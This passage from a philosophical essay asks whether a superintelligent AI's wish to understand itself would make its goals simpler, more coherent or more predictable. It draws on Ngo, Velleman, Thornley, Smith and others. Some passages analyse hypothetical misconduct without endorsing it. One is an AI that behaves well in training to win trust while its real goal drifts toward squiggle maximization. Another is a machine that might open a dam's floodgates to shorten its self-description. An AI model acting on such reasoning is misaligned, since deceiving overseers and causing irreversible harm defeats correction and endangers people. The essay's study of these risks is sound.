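Velleman gives the phrase a definite meaning, but it doesn't help Ngo much. An agent that acts on its stronger motive can explain what it did by citing that motive, so its action makes sense to it as Velleman means it. But the agent may lack foresight, because it doesn't know today which motive will be stronger tomorrow. It could fix this by bringing both motives under one principle, or by adding a rule for each type of conflict as it arises. A third commenter thinks morality may develop in the second way, as other skills do,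 with an expert's rules becoming finer and gaining more exceptions. Each rule the agent adds makes it easier for the agent to predict itself, but also lengthens the agent's description. So a desire for foresight gives the agent a reason to have settled values, though not necessarily few or simple ones.

### From utilitarians to squiggles

In 2024, Ngo set out an argument that the process could go much further and end in a squiggle maximizer, an AI that fills the universe with a small physical pattern of no value to humans. He offered it as his own reconstruction of the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and did not claim to endorse it. It has three premises:

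1. As AIs become more intelligent, they compress their representations of the world more.
2. The simplest goals resemble squiggle maximization.
3. As AIs become more intelligent, their goals therefore converge toward goals of this kind.

The first premise rests on the idea that intelligence is largely the ability to find patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a photograph can remember "cat" and a few details the word leaves out, instead of every dot. A scientific law similarly summarizes thousands of observations.

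In support of the second premise, Ngo argues that simple goals are likely to have two features. First, they break down into parts that an agent can evaluate separately and add up. If each squiggle is worth one point, the agent can count squiggles without considering how they affect each other. Second, they have broad scope. "Make squiggles in this room" is more complex than "make squiggles everywhere we can reach" because it requires a definition of a room that covers doorways, balconies and half-demolished walls.

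The third premise needs an explanation of why training wouldn't prevent this, since an AI that openly made squiggles would presumably get low marks. Ngo's explanation is that an AI that understood its situation might behave well to gain people's trust. Its behavior would then depend very little on its goal, so any pressure toward simplicity could keep simplifying the goal without any visible change in what the AI did.

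Ngo compares this to a disagreement among utilitarians about what welfare is. Some say it is a list of good things, such as knowledge and friendship, which preserves much of what people ordinarily value but takes a long time to specify. Others say welfare is getting what one wants, which removes the need for a list but gives trivial or senseless wants the same standing as serious ones. Hedonic utilitarians say that only pleasure matters. The most extreme of them want to fill the universe with "hedonium," matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and don't mind whether any of that happiness is in human minds. If we knew which small brain circuits produced happiness most efficiently, hedonium would consist of endless copies of them. In Ngo's analogy, a squiggle maximizer has similar motives, but the pattern it wants to copy appeals to us even less.

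Hedonic utilitarians started from several things they cared about, including pleasure, and kept one, rather than searching all possible goals for the shortest. The analogy therefore makes it plausible that an AI would reduce its many values to one of them, but not that it would adopt a pattern it had never cared about, as the argument requires. *Value systematization* itself gives reasons for doubt. An AI's earlier values would make squiggles seem an alien and undesirable goal, and its conservatism could keep it from adopting them. An artificial network also has much more capacity than a human brain, so it has less need to compress its goals.

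Ngo's first premise is about intelligence and would apply even to a machine with no wish to understand itself. The drive for self-understanding could affect his third premise by giving the machine its own motive to simplify its goals. It could also change which goals counted as simple. A machine that got one point per squiggle could explain everything it did one squiggle at a time. If it wanted a beautiful city, it would have to refer to the surrounding buildings to explain why it had put up a particular one. So a machine that wanted as much causal-psychological understanding as possible would have some reason to prefer goals that break down into parts. A machine that sought narrative understanding would have the opposite preference, because events make a story only through their connections.

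### Compressed beliefs and compressed goals

Ngo also considered several objections to his own argument, including that compressed knowledge is slow to use. One could in theory derive all of chemistry from the Standard Model, physicists' account of the elementary particles, but it is very hard to work out from it what happens on the scale of everyday objects. People and language models therefore store many facts that they could in principle derive. A mind that discovers a deep principle may have to store it in addition to those facts, which would take more space than storing the facts alone.

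Ngo accepts this and revises his first premise. He now says that intelligent minds tend to make their representations more systematic by arranging them in a hierarchy, where a few simple representations at the top could generate the many below. His example is a park ranger who knows many facts about the animals in her park and then learns about evolution. She still remembers the facts, but she can now group them under ideas like kin altruism, the tendency of animals to help their relatives, and make better guesses about a species that has just moved in.

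A self-understanding machine would also do better to keep a description of itself at each level, such as "I am tightening a bolt," "I am repairing the pump" and "I am keeping the factory running." If it knew only its final goal, it might need a long calculation to find out what it was doing this afternoon. The drive to understand itself might lead it to arrange these descriptions under a few final goals, but it wouldn't lead it to discard the lower ones.

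We therefore have to distinguish a simple goal from a simple agent. *Value systematization* notes that an agent may need more complex strategies to pursue a simpler value. A utilitarian has one value, but to act on it she has to predict the effects of everything she does, while someone who just keeps her promises only has to remember them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) draws a similar distinction about training, noting that arguments from simplicity usually consider a goal in isolation and not all the weights (parameters) involved in pursuing it. A machine that wanted to understand all of its own workings would have to understand its strategies as well as its goal, so a simpler goal could leave it with more to understand.

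*The behavioral selection model* also treats simplicity as only one of several influences on the motives that come out of training. Another is speed, which may favor a jumble of habits for particular situations, because an AI with such habits doesn't have to reason from a distant goal to its next step. The AI may also keep much of what it learned from imitating human text, and the motives its developers intended may have a head start because the developers make them salient to it. If these influences are strong, an AI could come out of training with complicated motives even though training favors simple ones, and a drive toward self-understanding would then have a lot to compress.

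Another objection is that beliefs have to fit the world, and simple theories often fit it better, but nothing similar constrains goals. An AI might therefore have highly systematic beliefs and still keep goals that use untidy human concepts. Ngo replies that there is no sharp line between beliefs and goals, since wanting something as an end is much like believing that it would be good. He also argues that an agent has practical reasons to systematize its goals. An agent that pursues a goal very hard will keep running into cases that its concepts don't clearly cover. If it decides these cases arbitrarily, its concepts will become more and more complicated, whereas it could settle them all with a few unifying principles.

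For an agent with Velleman's drive, the connection is more direct. The agent's description of its own goals is itself a belief, so whatever compresses its beliefs should also compress that description. If the agent then acts as the description predicts, its goals will be compressed too. But this would happen only if the description became simpler than the agent's actual conduct, and the example of the machine that helps or refuses shows why that is unlikely. After 464 decisions, the machine understands itself better with the longer description. It would live by the shorter one only if it misunderstood itself or deliberately decided to become simpler. We shouldn't expect a superintelligence to misunderstand itself this way, and it would decide to become simpler only if it had something like a maximized aim.

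A further objection is that smarter creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A dog has more complex goals than a single-celled paramecium, and people have more complex goals than dogs. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Intelligence may let a mind represent any given goal more briefly, but it also lets the mind have new goals, so the full description of its goals may get longer. A mind that represents its goals systematically can accommodate this, because many goals can fit under a few principles.

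The drive toward self-understanding does not stop an agent's goals from multiplying if it is only a conditional aim. An agent with that aim avoids what it doesn't understand, and it has less to avoid as it becomes more intelligent. Greater intelligence would therefore loosen the constraint that self-understanding places on goals, and a superintelligence could understand itself while pursuing goals that would bewilder any human.

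### Even numbers and the edge of the earth

Ngo and his critics argued at greatest length over the objection that a shorter representation of a goal isn't the same as a simpler goal. Suppose an AI is choosing a number from 1 to 10 and wants to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. There are 1,024 possible sets of numbers from 1 to 10, so without a better method the AI would need 10 bits to specify the set it wants. If it then learns the concept of an even number, it can describe its goal as picking an even number, which may take fewer bits. Its ontology, or stock of concepts, has changed, but it still has the same goal and will pick the same numbers as before.

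If all simplification were like this, even very strong pressure toward short descriptions wouldn't affect what an AI did. The AI would learn shorter descriptions of whatever goals it had, and those goals could be as varied as before.

Ngo answers with the example of someone who believes that the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. When she learns that the earth is round, her goal becomes more complicated, because she can now describe it only by imagining a world where the laws of physics are different and all the photographs from space are fakes. Ngo thinks that the pressure that simplified her beliefs will also discourage her from keeping such an awkward goal. She is more likely to adapt it to something simple in her new ontology, such as going into space, reaching one of the poles, or extending the frontiers of human exploration. These goals would lead her to do different things.

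He thinks the same happens, less dramatically, when a concept turns out to be messy. Someone might have a goal about air, which she thinks is a basic substance. She then learns that air is about 78 percent nitrogen and 21 percent oxygen, and it becomes unclear whether a mixture with 77 percent nitrogen counts, or the right mixture at a thousand times the pressure. Instead of settling every such question, she might switch to a goal about gases in general, until she finds that "gas" is messy too.

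Both sides are right about their own examples. The new concept of even numbers picks out the same things as the old list, so the goal survives. Nothing in the new ontology corresponds to the flat earth, so a goal that depends on it has to change or lapse. The critic who proposed the even-numbers example allows that some parts of a goal may be impossible to rescue in a new ontology, but expects them to be small. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often a superintelligence would find that its old concepts have no counterpart in its new ontology. Bostrom mentions the question only in a footnote, where he says that an agent whose ontology changes might translate its goal into the new terms.

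In cases like the even numbers, a drive toward self-understanding should do no more than lead the agent to notice the shorter description. It may well have more effect when a concept breaks down. An explorer who knows that the earth is round would find it hard to explain why she was still packing for a trip to its edge, and even a conditional aim would count against the trip. But the aim wouldn't determine what she did instead. She could make sense of going into space, reaching the pole or staying at home, so her choice would depend on what had attracted her to the edge. The pole might suit her if she had wanted to see something nobody had seen before, but if she had wanted to look over a very high cliff, she could find one nearby.

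The claim that the simplest goals are patterns of molecules also depends on the agent's ontology. *Value systematization* points out that even a superintelligence would have concepts at many levels, not only that of atoms. Maximizing intelligence or power might be about as simple for it as making squiggles, and maximizing human flourishing might be nearly as simple. It is a separate question whether a machine that preferred simple goals would be likely to choose one that was good for us.

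### Storage costs

An agent can also have reason to simplify its goals just to save resources, apart from training or any wish to understand itself. Bostrom generally expects agents to protect their final goals from change, but he lists the resources needed to store those goals among the exceptions. If part of a goal takes a lot of memory or computation and is very unlikely to ever matter, the agent may serve its current goals better by deleting that part. For example, an AI that runs a hospital might have detailed preferences about how to treat patients from other planets. It could delete those preferences and use the space to help the patients it has.

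As with Carlsmith's pointers, the storage saved would usually be negligible for a superintelligence. The processing saved could be more significant. If the machine had to check a clause of its goal before every decision, and made a trillion decisions a day, even a short clause might be worth removing.

Bostrom's reason resembles the one in the worked example, since both make a clause that rarely applies a candidate for removal. But the two reasons can lead to different choices when a rare case matters a great deal. Suppose the machine that answers requests has a clause telling it to refuse any request to open the floodgates of a certain dam. The clause takes 30 bits and will apply once in a million decisions. Picking out one decision in a million takes only about 20 bits, so the machine could shorten the description of its record by dropping the clause and noting a single exception. If it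 had a maximized aim, it could save those 20 bits too by opening the gates. An agent trimming its goal only for Bostrom's reason would consider how bad the flood would be by the standards of that goal, and would probably keep the clause. The length of a description doesn't depend on what is at stake in a decision, so a machine that simplified itself only to be easier to understand could discard the parts of its goal that mattered most.

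## Coherence: consistent preferences, unified values and fit with one's history

A machine's goals could each be simple and still conflict, like those of a person who wants both a quiet life and a career in politics. An agent trying to understand itself would plausibly want to remove such conflicts. Calling an agent coherent may mean that its preferences are consistent, that a few principles unify its values, or that its conduct fits its history, and an agent can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

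### The money pump

Decision theorists usually defend consistency by describing how inconsistent preferences can lead to losses. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns A. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and $1. The agent prefers C, so it accepts. It then pays a second dollar to trade C for B, and a third to trade B for A. The agent now has what it started with and is $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

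*Money-Pump Arguments*, a study of such reasoning, sets a stricter test. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. The simple pump fails this test if the offers stop as soon as the agent declines one. An agent that looks ahead knows that if it accepts the second offer, B, it will go on to pay for A. It therefore declines and keeps C, which it prefers to A, having paid $1 for one trade. A dealer would need a cleverer series of offers to exploit a superintelligence, and philosophers have designed some.

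Even a successful pump of this kind shows only that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. Decision theorists usually want more. They want a rational agent to maximize expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number, weighting the numbers by their probabilities and choosing the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences fit this description if they satisfy four axioms:

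- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: its preference between two options stays the same if we mix each with the same chance of some third option.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

An agent can avoid circular preferences without satisfying transitivity, because it might have no preference between A and C. Ruling out circles therefore doesn't establish transitivity unless we also assume at least completeness. Philosophers have devised other money pumps for completeness and the remaining axioms, and people who write about AI have argued most about the one for completeness.

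### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" show that agents that don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, which leave them worse off than another strategy they could have followed. Thornley (2023) replied in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, describes agents that satisfy its axioms, and it doesn't follow that agents that violate them will lose anything.

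Thornley's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences, such as a machine that cares about a forest and a library but has no exchange rate between them. It doesn't prefer saving either one, but it isn't indifferent either, because adding a dollar to one side wouldn't make it prefer that side. Suppose it holds a contract that saves the forest and pays it $1. A dealer offers to swap this for a contract that saves the library, and the machine accepts because it has no preference between the two. The dealer then offers to swap that for a contract that saves the forest and pays nothing. If the machine accepts again, it is back to saving the forest but has lost the dollar.

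Thornley points out that the agent can prevent this with a simple policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The machine has turned down the forest with a dollar, so it refuses the forest without the dollar and keeps the library. This doesn't require it to act against its preferences, because it has no preference between the library and the forest.

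One commenter argued that the argument against circles, combined with the Complete Class Theorem (a result in statistics about decision rules that no other rule dominates), is a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the argument against circles doesn't establish transitivity, which the conclusion requires. Another critic thought Thornley was disputing the theorems' assumptions rather than their existence. This critic found completeness reasonable, and challenged him to describe a powerful and economically useful system that lacked it and didn't seem silly.

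The discussion also showed that some ways of handling gaps fail. Suppose a machine trades only when it strictly prefers the dealer's offer. It starts with the plain forest contract, which it could swap for the library contract and then get back with a dollar added. It refuses the first swap because it does not strictly prefer the library, so it never gets the dollar. If it knew that both offers were coming, it could plan to accept both.

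Thornley seems right that exploitation isn't inevitable. But his critic's challenge is about which systems people are likely to build, and a theorem about possible agents can't settle that.

### Would self-understanding break the circle?

The agent that trades in a circle can explain everything it does. It paid for C because it preferred C to A, and it can foresee that it will pay for B next. So a conditional aim wouldn't stop any of the three trades. If the agent objects to the circle, it does so because it wants to keep its money.

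Whether an agent that pays to trade in a circle has lost anything also depends on what it thinks it is doing. Someone who loves haggling may end up with the item she started with and feel that she paid for three rounds of haggling at a dollar each. She has not been exploited, any more than someone who pays for a fairground ride that ends where it started.

But circular preferences do leave a gap in the agent's self-knowledge. If the dealer offers A, B and C all at once, the agent can't work out from its preferences which it will take, because for each option there is another it likes better. The machine with the forest and the library has the same difficulty with only two options. Either agent could remove the difficulty with an arbitrary rule, such as taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It would then know what it would do and why, even though its preferences were still circular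 or incomplete. Consistent preferences are therefore only one way for an agent to predict its own choices.

### A million unrelated entries

Consistent preferences can also be very complicated. A table could list a million outcomes, with a different random number beside each. An agent that always prefers the outcome with the higher number can't have circular preferences, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. Its preferences are complete, since every outcome has a number. If it ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of these numbers, it satisfies the other axioms too. But its preferences may have nothing to do with one another. For example, it might prefer twelve lighthouses to eleven, but also prefer three to eleven.

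*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay defending the kind of argument Thornley criticizes, illustrates the same freedom with pizza. Three toppings can be ranked in six ways, and an agent with any of these rankings would avoid paying to go in circles, so the argument can't be used to determine whether pineapple is better than mushroom. Specifying an agent's ranking of a million outcomes takes about 18.5 million bits, while the previous section's goal of helping whoever asks takes 20 bits, but both goals are equally consistent. As the philosopher Johanna Thoma explains, expected utility theory doesn't prescribe the content of an agent's ends, and only rules out certain combinations.

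So even if every superintelligence had to be consistent, we couldn't conclude that its goals would be simple. To get from consistency to anything like simplicity, we would need a reason for the entries in the table to have something in common.

### Smith on unified desires

The philosopher Michael Smith offered such a reason in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. He asks us to consider whether a more general desire would justify and explain our many desires for particular things. Suppose a woman wants to visit her aunt, write to an old teacher and feed a neighbor's cat. She might realize that all three people have been kind to her, and come to want to repay kindness in general. Her desires would then support each other in a way they didn't before. Smith restates the requirement in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), where he says we can criticize someone's desires if they aren't suitably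 general or don't belong to a maximally coherent and unified set.

*Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* describes one of Smith's main additions to earlier accounts of practical reason as the agent's concern that her overall pattern of desires be coherent and justified. Like Velleman's drive, this is a motive about one's other motives. But Smith's agent wants to be able to justify her desires, while Velleman's agent wants to be able to explain what she does. Someone can explain his actions without being able to justify the desires behind them, like the man who understands his spiteful acts but doesn't approve of them.

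The reason to want unified values is also less obvious than it looks. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao thinks the most natural explanation for philosophers' preference for unified moral theories is that such theories are more likely to be true. Suppose there are ten kinds of act that might be wrong. If the wrongness of each is a separate matter, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of right and wrong. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are ten candidates for that feature, there are only ten. When both theories fit the facts, those facts were about a hundred times more likely under the unified theory. Copying is a better explanation than coincidence for two students handing in the same essay for a similar reason.

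This reasoning works only if there are moral facts for a theory to get right. Zhao looks for other reasons to want unity and finds them weak. For example, unified theories aren't reliably easier to use, given how much a utilitarian has to calculate. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett admitted that he pursued general moral principles out of a personal wish to be "whole and interconnected." He wanted to understand some of his attitudes as parts or results of more general ones. Zhao objects that we shouldn't judge other people by principles we accept only because they suit our own taste for order.

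Bennett's wish is very close to a drive toward self-understanding, and Zhao's objection to it doesn't apply to an agent that is only arranging its own goals. A machine that shared Bennett's wish would have a reason to unify its goals. Velleman's drive doesn't have to take that form, though. There are facts about a machine's motives, so the machine can reason about them as Zhao reasons about moral facts. If it notices that it repairs bridges, cleans rivers and vaccinates cattle, it may suspect that a single motive lies behind all three. But if it has three separate motives, the unified explanation is false, and the machine will eventually surprise itself. Its wish to know its motives gives it a reason to discover whatever unity they have, but not to create more.

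### The fanatic

Smith's requirement might also seem to favor fanatics. A man who cares only about the height of a tower he is building wants stone, laborers and dry weather for that one purpose. A woman who loves her children, her garden and the cello has much less unified desires. If rational people seek as much unity as they can get, it seems she should become more like him.

The best defense is that Smith's procedure starts from the desires a person already has and looks for something that explains them. If the woman gave up her garden and her cello, she would have fewer desires to explain, but she wouldn't have explained the ones she gave up. So the procedure gives her no reason to become a fanatic. A machine that maximizes an aim might still discard desires instead of explaining them.

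The defense doesn't help with someone who is already a fanatic, because his desires are as unified as they could be and Smith's procedure gives no grounds for criticizing them. Smith comes close to accepting this. He imagines a world where everyone wants only as much pleasure as possible, and says their agreement would still be arbitrary because people in another possible world might all want only something else. He had hoped that rational people would converge on the same desires as they argued about what was desirable, but he now regards his argument for this as a failure.

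To show why, Smith invents two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. One becomes a utilitarian, and the other concludes that morality consists of principles no one could reasonably reject. To decide which of them started from better premises, we would already have to know what is desirable.

Smith's current argument relies less on unity. He argues that to succeed reliably at acting on its reasons, an ideal agent would have to want, among other things, not to interfere with its own later pursuits. Someone could have maximally unified desires and lack this one, he notes, so unity doesn't rule out undermining one's own later pursuits.

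### Acting in character

People often make sense of what they do by looking at their past. For example, a woman might want both to visit her difficult father in December and to stay at home, and be unable to say which she wants more. But she has gone every year since her mother died and knows why she started, so she isn't puzzled when she finds herself packing. The trip makes sense as something she does, even though she is still conflicted and no principle has reconciled her two wishes.

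*One Self per Customer?*, a paper on whether each person has a single self, gives the example of a commuter who accuses a railway employee of incompetence after months of cancelled trains and wrong announcements. He may well prefer to be polite, but anyone who knows about those months, including him, can understand the outburst. The paper compares a life to a melody, in which each note gets its significance from the notes around it.

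Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences also depends on the past. An observer who saw the machine refuse the forest contract might think it preferred the library. The machine would know that it refused because it had already given up a better version of that contract. It avoids exploitation by remembering what it has done, without deciding whether it cares more about the forest or the library.

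Fit with history is a weak constraint if it requires only a precedent, because a superintelligence with a thousand years of records could find a precedent for almost anything. To explain a new act by an earlier one, it would also need to know the motive behind the earlier act and have reason to believe that it still had that motive. A man who pours his coffee down the sink every morning can predict that he will do it again without knowing why. A superintelligence may likewise be able to predict its own behavior from repetition without being able to explain it.

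### Agents that live in segments

In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) doubts that people are, or should be, unified agents whose preferences, values or past hold together over a whole life. All three kinds of coherence might seem to require such an agent. Millgram lists many versions of the idea that agents are unified, including the claim, which he attributes to Velleman among others, that they act so as to understand what they are doing and why. His main target is the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thinks that long-term policies about what counts as a reason unify a person over time.

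Millgram describes human beings as "serial hyperspecializers." We learn the standards and vocabulary of one niche, such as a profession, and can later leave it and learn those of another. Our policies work within a niche because its main features stay the same. Millgram thinks we should expect these policies to fail when we have to leave it.

Millgram's example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumors and not let politics affect his career. Then he loses his post, and the supervisor tells him that times are bound to get better. All his policies favor staying. If he drops them all and flees, Bratman's theory has trouble explaining how the decision can be his own, since none of his policies supports it. Millgram thinks fleeing would be a clear case of someone thinking for himself.

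Bratman replies that people in such situations draw on broader policies about how to deal with the unexpected. Millgram doubts that any policy could cover everything. Each niche has concepts that outsiders don't understand, so nobody could understand a policy that covered them all. He adds that AI researchers in the 1980s tried to produce intelligence from collections of rules and had to give up. A superintelligence might understand far more niches than any person, which weakens the argument about concepts. But it could still meet circumstances it hadn't considered when it formed a policy, and the policy might be a bad guide to them.

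*One Self per Customer?* finds disunity in much more ordinary lives. A woman may be strict with her staff and gentle with her children, and switch between the two on the way home without noticing. The paper argues that a life can contain several such "narrative threads" without a single story that includes them all. The threads still affect each other: at work she knows that she is a parent, some of her plans cover both work and home, and an office party may force her to blend the two roles.

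Such a person can be inconsistent over a day. At work she might pay a colleague $1 to give her the late shift, then pay another dollar at home to get rid of it. If she does this every day, she is a money pump, even though her preferences are consistent within each place. She can still understand herself very well if she knows how each place affects her, even without a principle that explains both her strictness and her gentleness.

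The professor's flight is a harder case, because it breaks with so much of his past. A drive that only let him act in line with his old policies would have kept him in Germany. But his flight makes sense in Velleman's causal-psychological way, because he has wanted to live all along, though none of his policies was about staying alive, and he has come to believe he is in danger. Millgram's example is therefore a serious problem for the view that an agent's long-term policies have to support whatever it does, and a smaller one for Velleman.

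### What Velleman's drive supports

Velleman's drive supports fit with history more directly than the other two kinds of coherence, as long as an agent's history includes its motives as well as its policies and habits. The beliefs an agent uses to make sense of itself come mostly from what it has wanted and done. Even a conditional aim would count against an action that the agent couldn't connect to any of its past motives or actions.

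But an agent can fit its history perfectly and still have inconsistent preferences. If the agent with circular preferences has traded around the circle a hundred times, it should expect to do so again, and it knows the preference behind every trade. Fit with history doesn't require unified values either. The official with a thousand fixed rules acts in character whenever she applies one of them, even though the rules have no common purpose. An agent may want to remove the circularity in its preferences to save money, or look for a common principle because it shares Bennett's taste for order, but it needs these motives in addition to Velleman's drive.

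## Self-prediction: what an agent can foresee about itself

An agent that acts in character can often predict itself from its past. It can also predict itself by announcing what it will do and then doing it.

### Gilbert and the batteries

The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that tells the story of its life as the adventures of a character named Gilbert. In Dennett's version, the story only follows events. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes Gilbert being hit by someone who looks like you. If somebody locks the robot in a closet, it calls for help and later sends a thank-you note to whoever let it out.

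Velleman points out that a robot clever enough to write the note could also announce that it was going into the closet, ask people not to lock the door, and then go in. It would have a good reason to do what it had said, because if it got stuck somewhere else, people would look for it in the wrong place.

So he gives Gilbert a disposition to keep its story about itself consistent with its actions, whichever comes first. Suppose one of Gilbert's subroutines is sending it to the supply closet for batteries, while another is sending it to the library to get a book for a professor. If Gilbert says it is heading for the closet, the disposition reinforces the battery subroutine, and Gilbert goes to the closet partly because it said it would. If it says it is heading for the library, the disposition reinforces the library subroutine instead, and Gilbert goes there.

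Gilbert's descriptions of its own states can affect its behavior in the same way. Once it has said that it is getting frightened in the locked closet, breaking down the door continues the story better than backing up its hard disk would. Its fear already inclined it to break down the door, and describing the fear makes it more likely to do so.

Velleman thinks people, too, sometimes do things because they predicted they would. He cites a study in which people who predicted that they would vote turned out at a higher rate than average, and he thinks many of them voted because of their prediction. Researchers have since tested whether language models can predict themselves, but this section is about how self-prediction would work in principle.

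It works only when the competing motives are not too unequal in strength. If Gilbert's batteries are nearly dead, saying "library" probably won't get it there. In that case, Gilbert can make only one correct prediction, just as an outside observer would.

### Epistemic freedom

When the competition is close, Gilbert can name either destination and be right. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, which he defines as the freedom "to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong" (quoted in Fernandes 2016, *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*).

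This kind of freedom doesn't require the future to be physically undetermined. In *Free Will XV*, a set of lecture notes, Holton quotes Velleman's distinction between a future that the laws of nature leave open and one that we could correctly describe in more than one way. Even if the laws of nature guarantee that Gilbert will say "library" and go there, it would also have been right if it had said "closet."

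Velleman thinks an agent can have this freedom even when it knows what will happen. In his example, a doctor tells a nurse where to take a patient. The evidence as a whole may prove that the nurse will take the patient to surgery, partly because it proves that the doctor will say so. But the doctor also knows that if he named the X-ray room instead, the nurse would go there.

Fernandes objects that a belief isn't justified just because it would come true if you held it. She imagines a boy, Carlo, whose mother buys whatever present he expects from Santa. If Carlo comes to expect a toy bear, he will get one. But before he expects it, he has no evidence that he will get a bear rather than something else, so he has no grounds to believe it. Gilbert seems to be in the same position before it names a destination.

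Fernandes prefers to explain our sense of freedom by our ignorance of what we will decide. The philosopher Isaac Levi holds a view of this kind. He argues that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, since an agent that has already ruled out every option but one has nothing left to deliberate about. Fernandes allows that an agent can still assign probabilities to its options while it deliberates, as long as it treats each one as a serious possibility.

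Gilbert can know where it is going once it has decided, whichever of them is right. Hieronymi (2026) observes in *Prediction and Decision* that predicting you will lose a match is different from deciding to throw it, but either way you believe you will lose. A machine that wanted to know its future could similarly study itself or make up its mind. If Levi is right, though, it couldn't know what it would decide while the question was still open, so it would have to decide sooner to know sooner.

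### Doing the opposite

Some agents can't gain foresight by announcing what they will do. Suppose an agent must choose 0 or 1 and first announces which it will choose.

| The agent's disposition | What it does after predicting 0 | What it does after predicting 1 | Which predictions are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what it predicted | 0 | 1 | Either |
| Choose 1 regardless | 1 | 1 | Only 1 |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | Neither |

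The last agent resembles Bob, a character in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). A machine predicts Bob's behavior with 99 percent accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. But Bob likes to prove predictions wrong, so when researchers show him one, it seems that either the machine must fail or Bob must stop rebelling. The same puzzle arises if Bob predicts himself. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) asks whether anything would prevent you from adopting and carrying out Bob's policy, and most people would say no.

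Other people can still predict Bob if they don't tell him the prediction before he acts. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) gives the example of Alice, who seals her prediction in an envelope that Bob opens only after he has acted. So Bob, like the thermostat, can be predictable to others but not to himself.

Bob can predict himself a little better if he announces the chance that he will do something. He does it if the announced chance is below 50 percent and refuses if it is above. If he tosses a coin when the chance is exactly 50 percent, then announcing 50 percent is correct, though he still can't foresee his choice.

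A machine that wants to foresee its own conduct mainly needs the first disposition in the table, which works equally well whether the machine predicts that it will make paperclips, collect stamps or run a hospital. If it were about equally drawn to a thousand possible projects, it could predict that it would carry out any one of them and be right. Its wish for foresight would give it a reason to choose one and carry it out, but no reason to choose the hospital over the paperclips. Self-fulfilling prediction therefore only weakly favors some goals over others.

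It does count against a few goals. A machine that wanted above all to defy predictions would have Bob's problem, and one with violent, erratic urges would often act on them instead of doing what it had announced. But these are a small share of the goals a machine could have, and the rest include goals that would be very good or very bad for humans.

When two options are closely matched, Gilbert picks whichever makes more sense as a continuation of its story so far. If neither does, it adds detail about its circumstances and internal states until one fits better. A robot with a different past might therefore make the opposite choice and find it just as intelligible.

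Velleman's example is about where a robot goes, so applying it to final goals is an inference. A machine might predict that it will care about paperclips next year, and the prediction might help make it care. If a prediction can do this for paperclips, it should be able to do it for human welfare too. Whether such a self-conception would last is a question about stability.

### What exact self-prediction costs

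Gilbert can predict that it will go to the library without calculating what its circuits will do, because the prediction helps cause the trip. An agent has a harder time foreseeing a choice it hasn't made yet.

Suppose a machine needs ten hours to work out the best design for a bridge. It could predict which design it will choose by running the same calculation in advance, but that would also take ten hours. It could run a copy of itself on a faster computer, but then it might as well use that computer to design the bridge.

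*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* connects this to the time hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science about how much computation some problems require. For example, some programs take n² steps on an input of size n, and no method can simulate all such programs in significantly fewer. Predicting an agent's choices might therefore take as much computation as making them. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* proves more broadly that the universe can't support more than one computer that is sure to predict the future faster than it occurs.

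Many choices take less work to predict. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* notes that we predict other people's actions every day, often successfully, but that predicting some actions accurately would require simulating a person with almost every detail of her memories and inclinations. You may easily predict that a friend will order coffee, but not which of two jobs she will accept.

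The machine could also gain foresight by deciding early. If it settled on a bridge design after one hour, it would know for the next nine what it was going to build. But it might miss a better design that it would have found in the eighth hour. An agent with a conditional aim has no reason to risk this, but one with a maximized aim might accept a worse bridge to know sooner.

An agent can't predict some things about itself, however much computation it uses. For example, a machine can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* proves a theorem of this kind, that "no physical computer is predictable to itself." The theorem holds because a computer's prediction can't be the opposite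 of itself.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) applies the same reasoning to agents. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for every agent, whether it would choose 0 or 1. We could then build an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and does the opposite of its prediction. The algorithm would be wrong about this agent, so no algorithm can be right about all of them. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) emphasizes that the obstacle comes from self-reference, not quantum randomness, so a machine couldn't avoid it by being deterministic.

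An agent may also be unable to tell how good its predictions are. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) sketches a proof that, across all environments of a certain kind, an algorithmic agent can't compute how far ahead its predictions will stay accurate.

These results rule out a machine that could correctly answer every question about its own future. They don't prevent Gilbert from knowing that it will fetch batteries this afternoon. They also give no reason to favor simple goals over complicated ones. The official with a thousand fixed rules can look up her next choice, but an agent that follows the very short rule "do the opposite of whatever you predict" can't correctly announce its own.

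### Goals, moves and results

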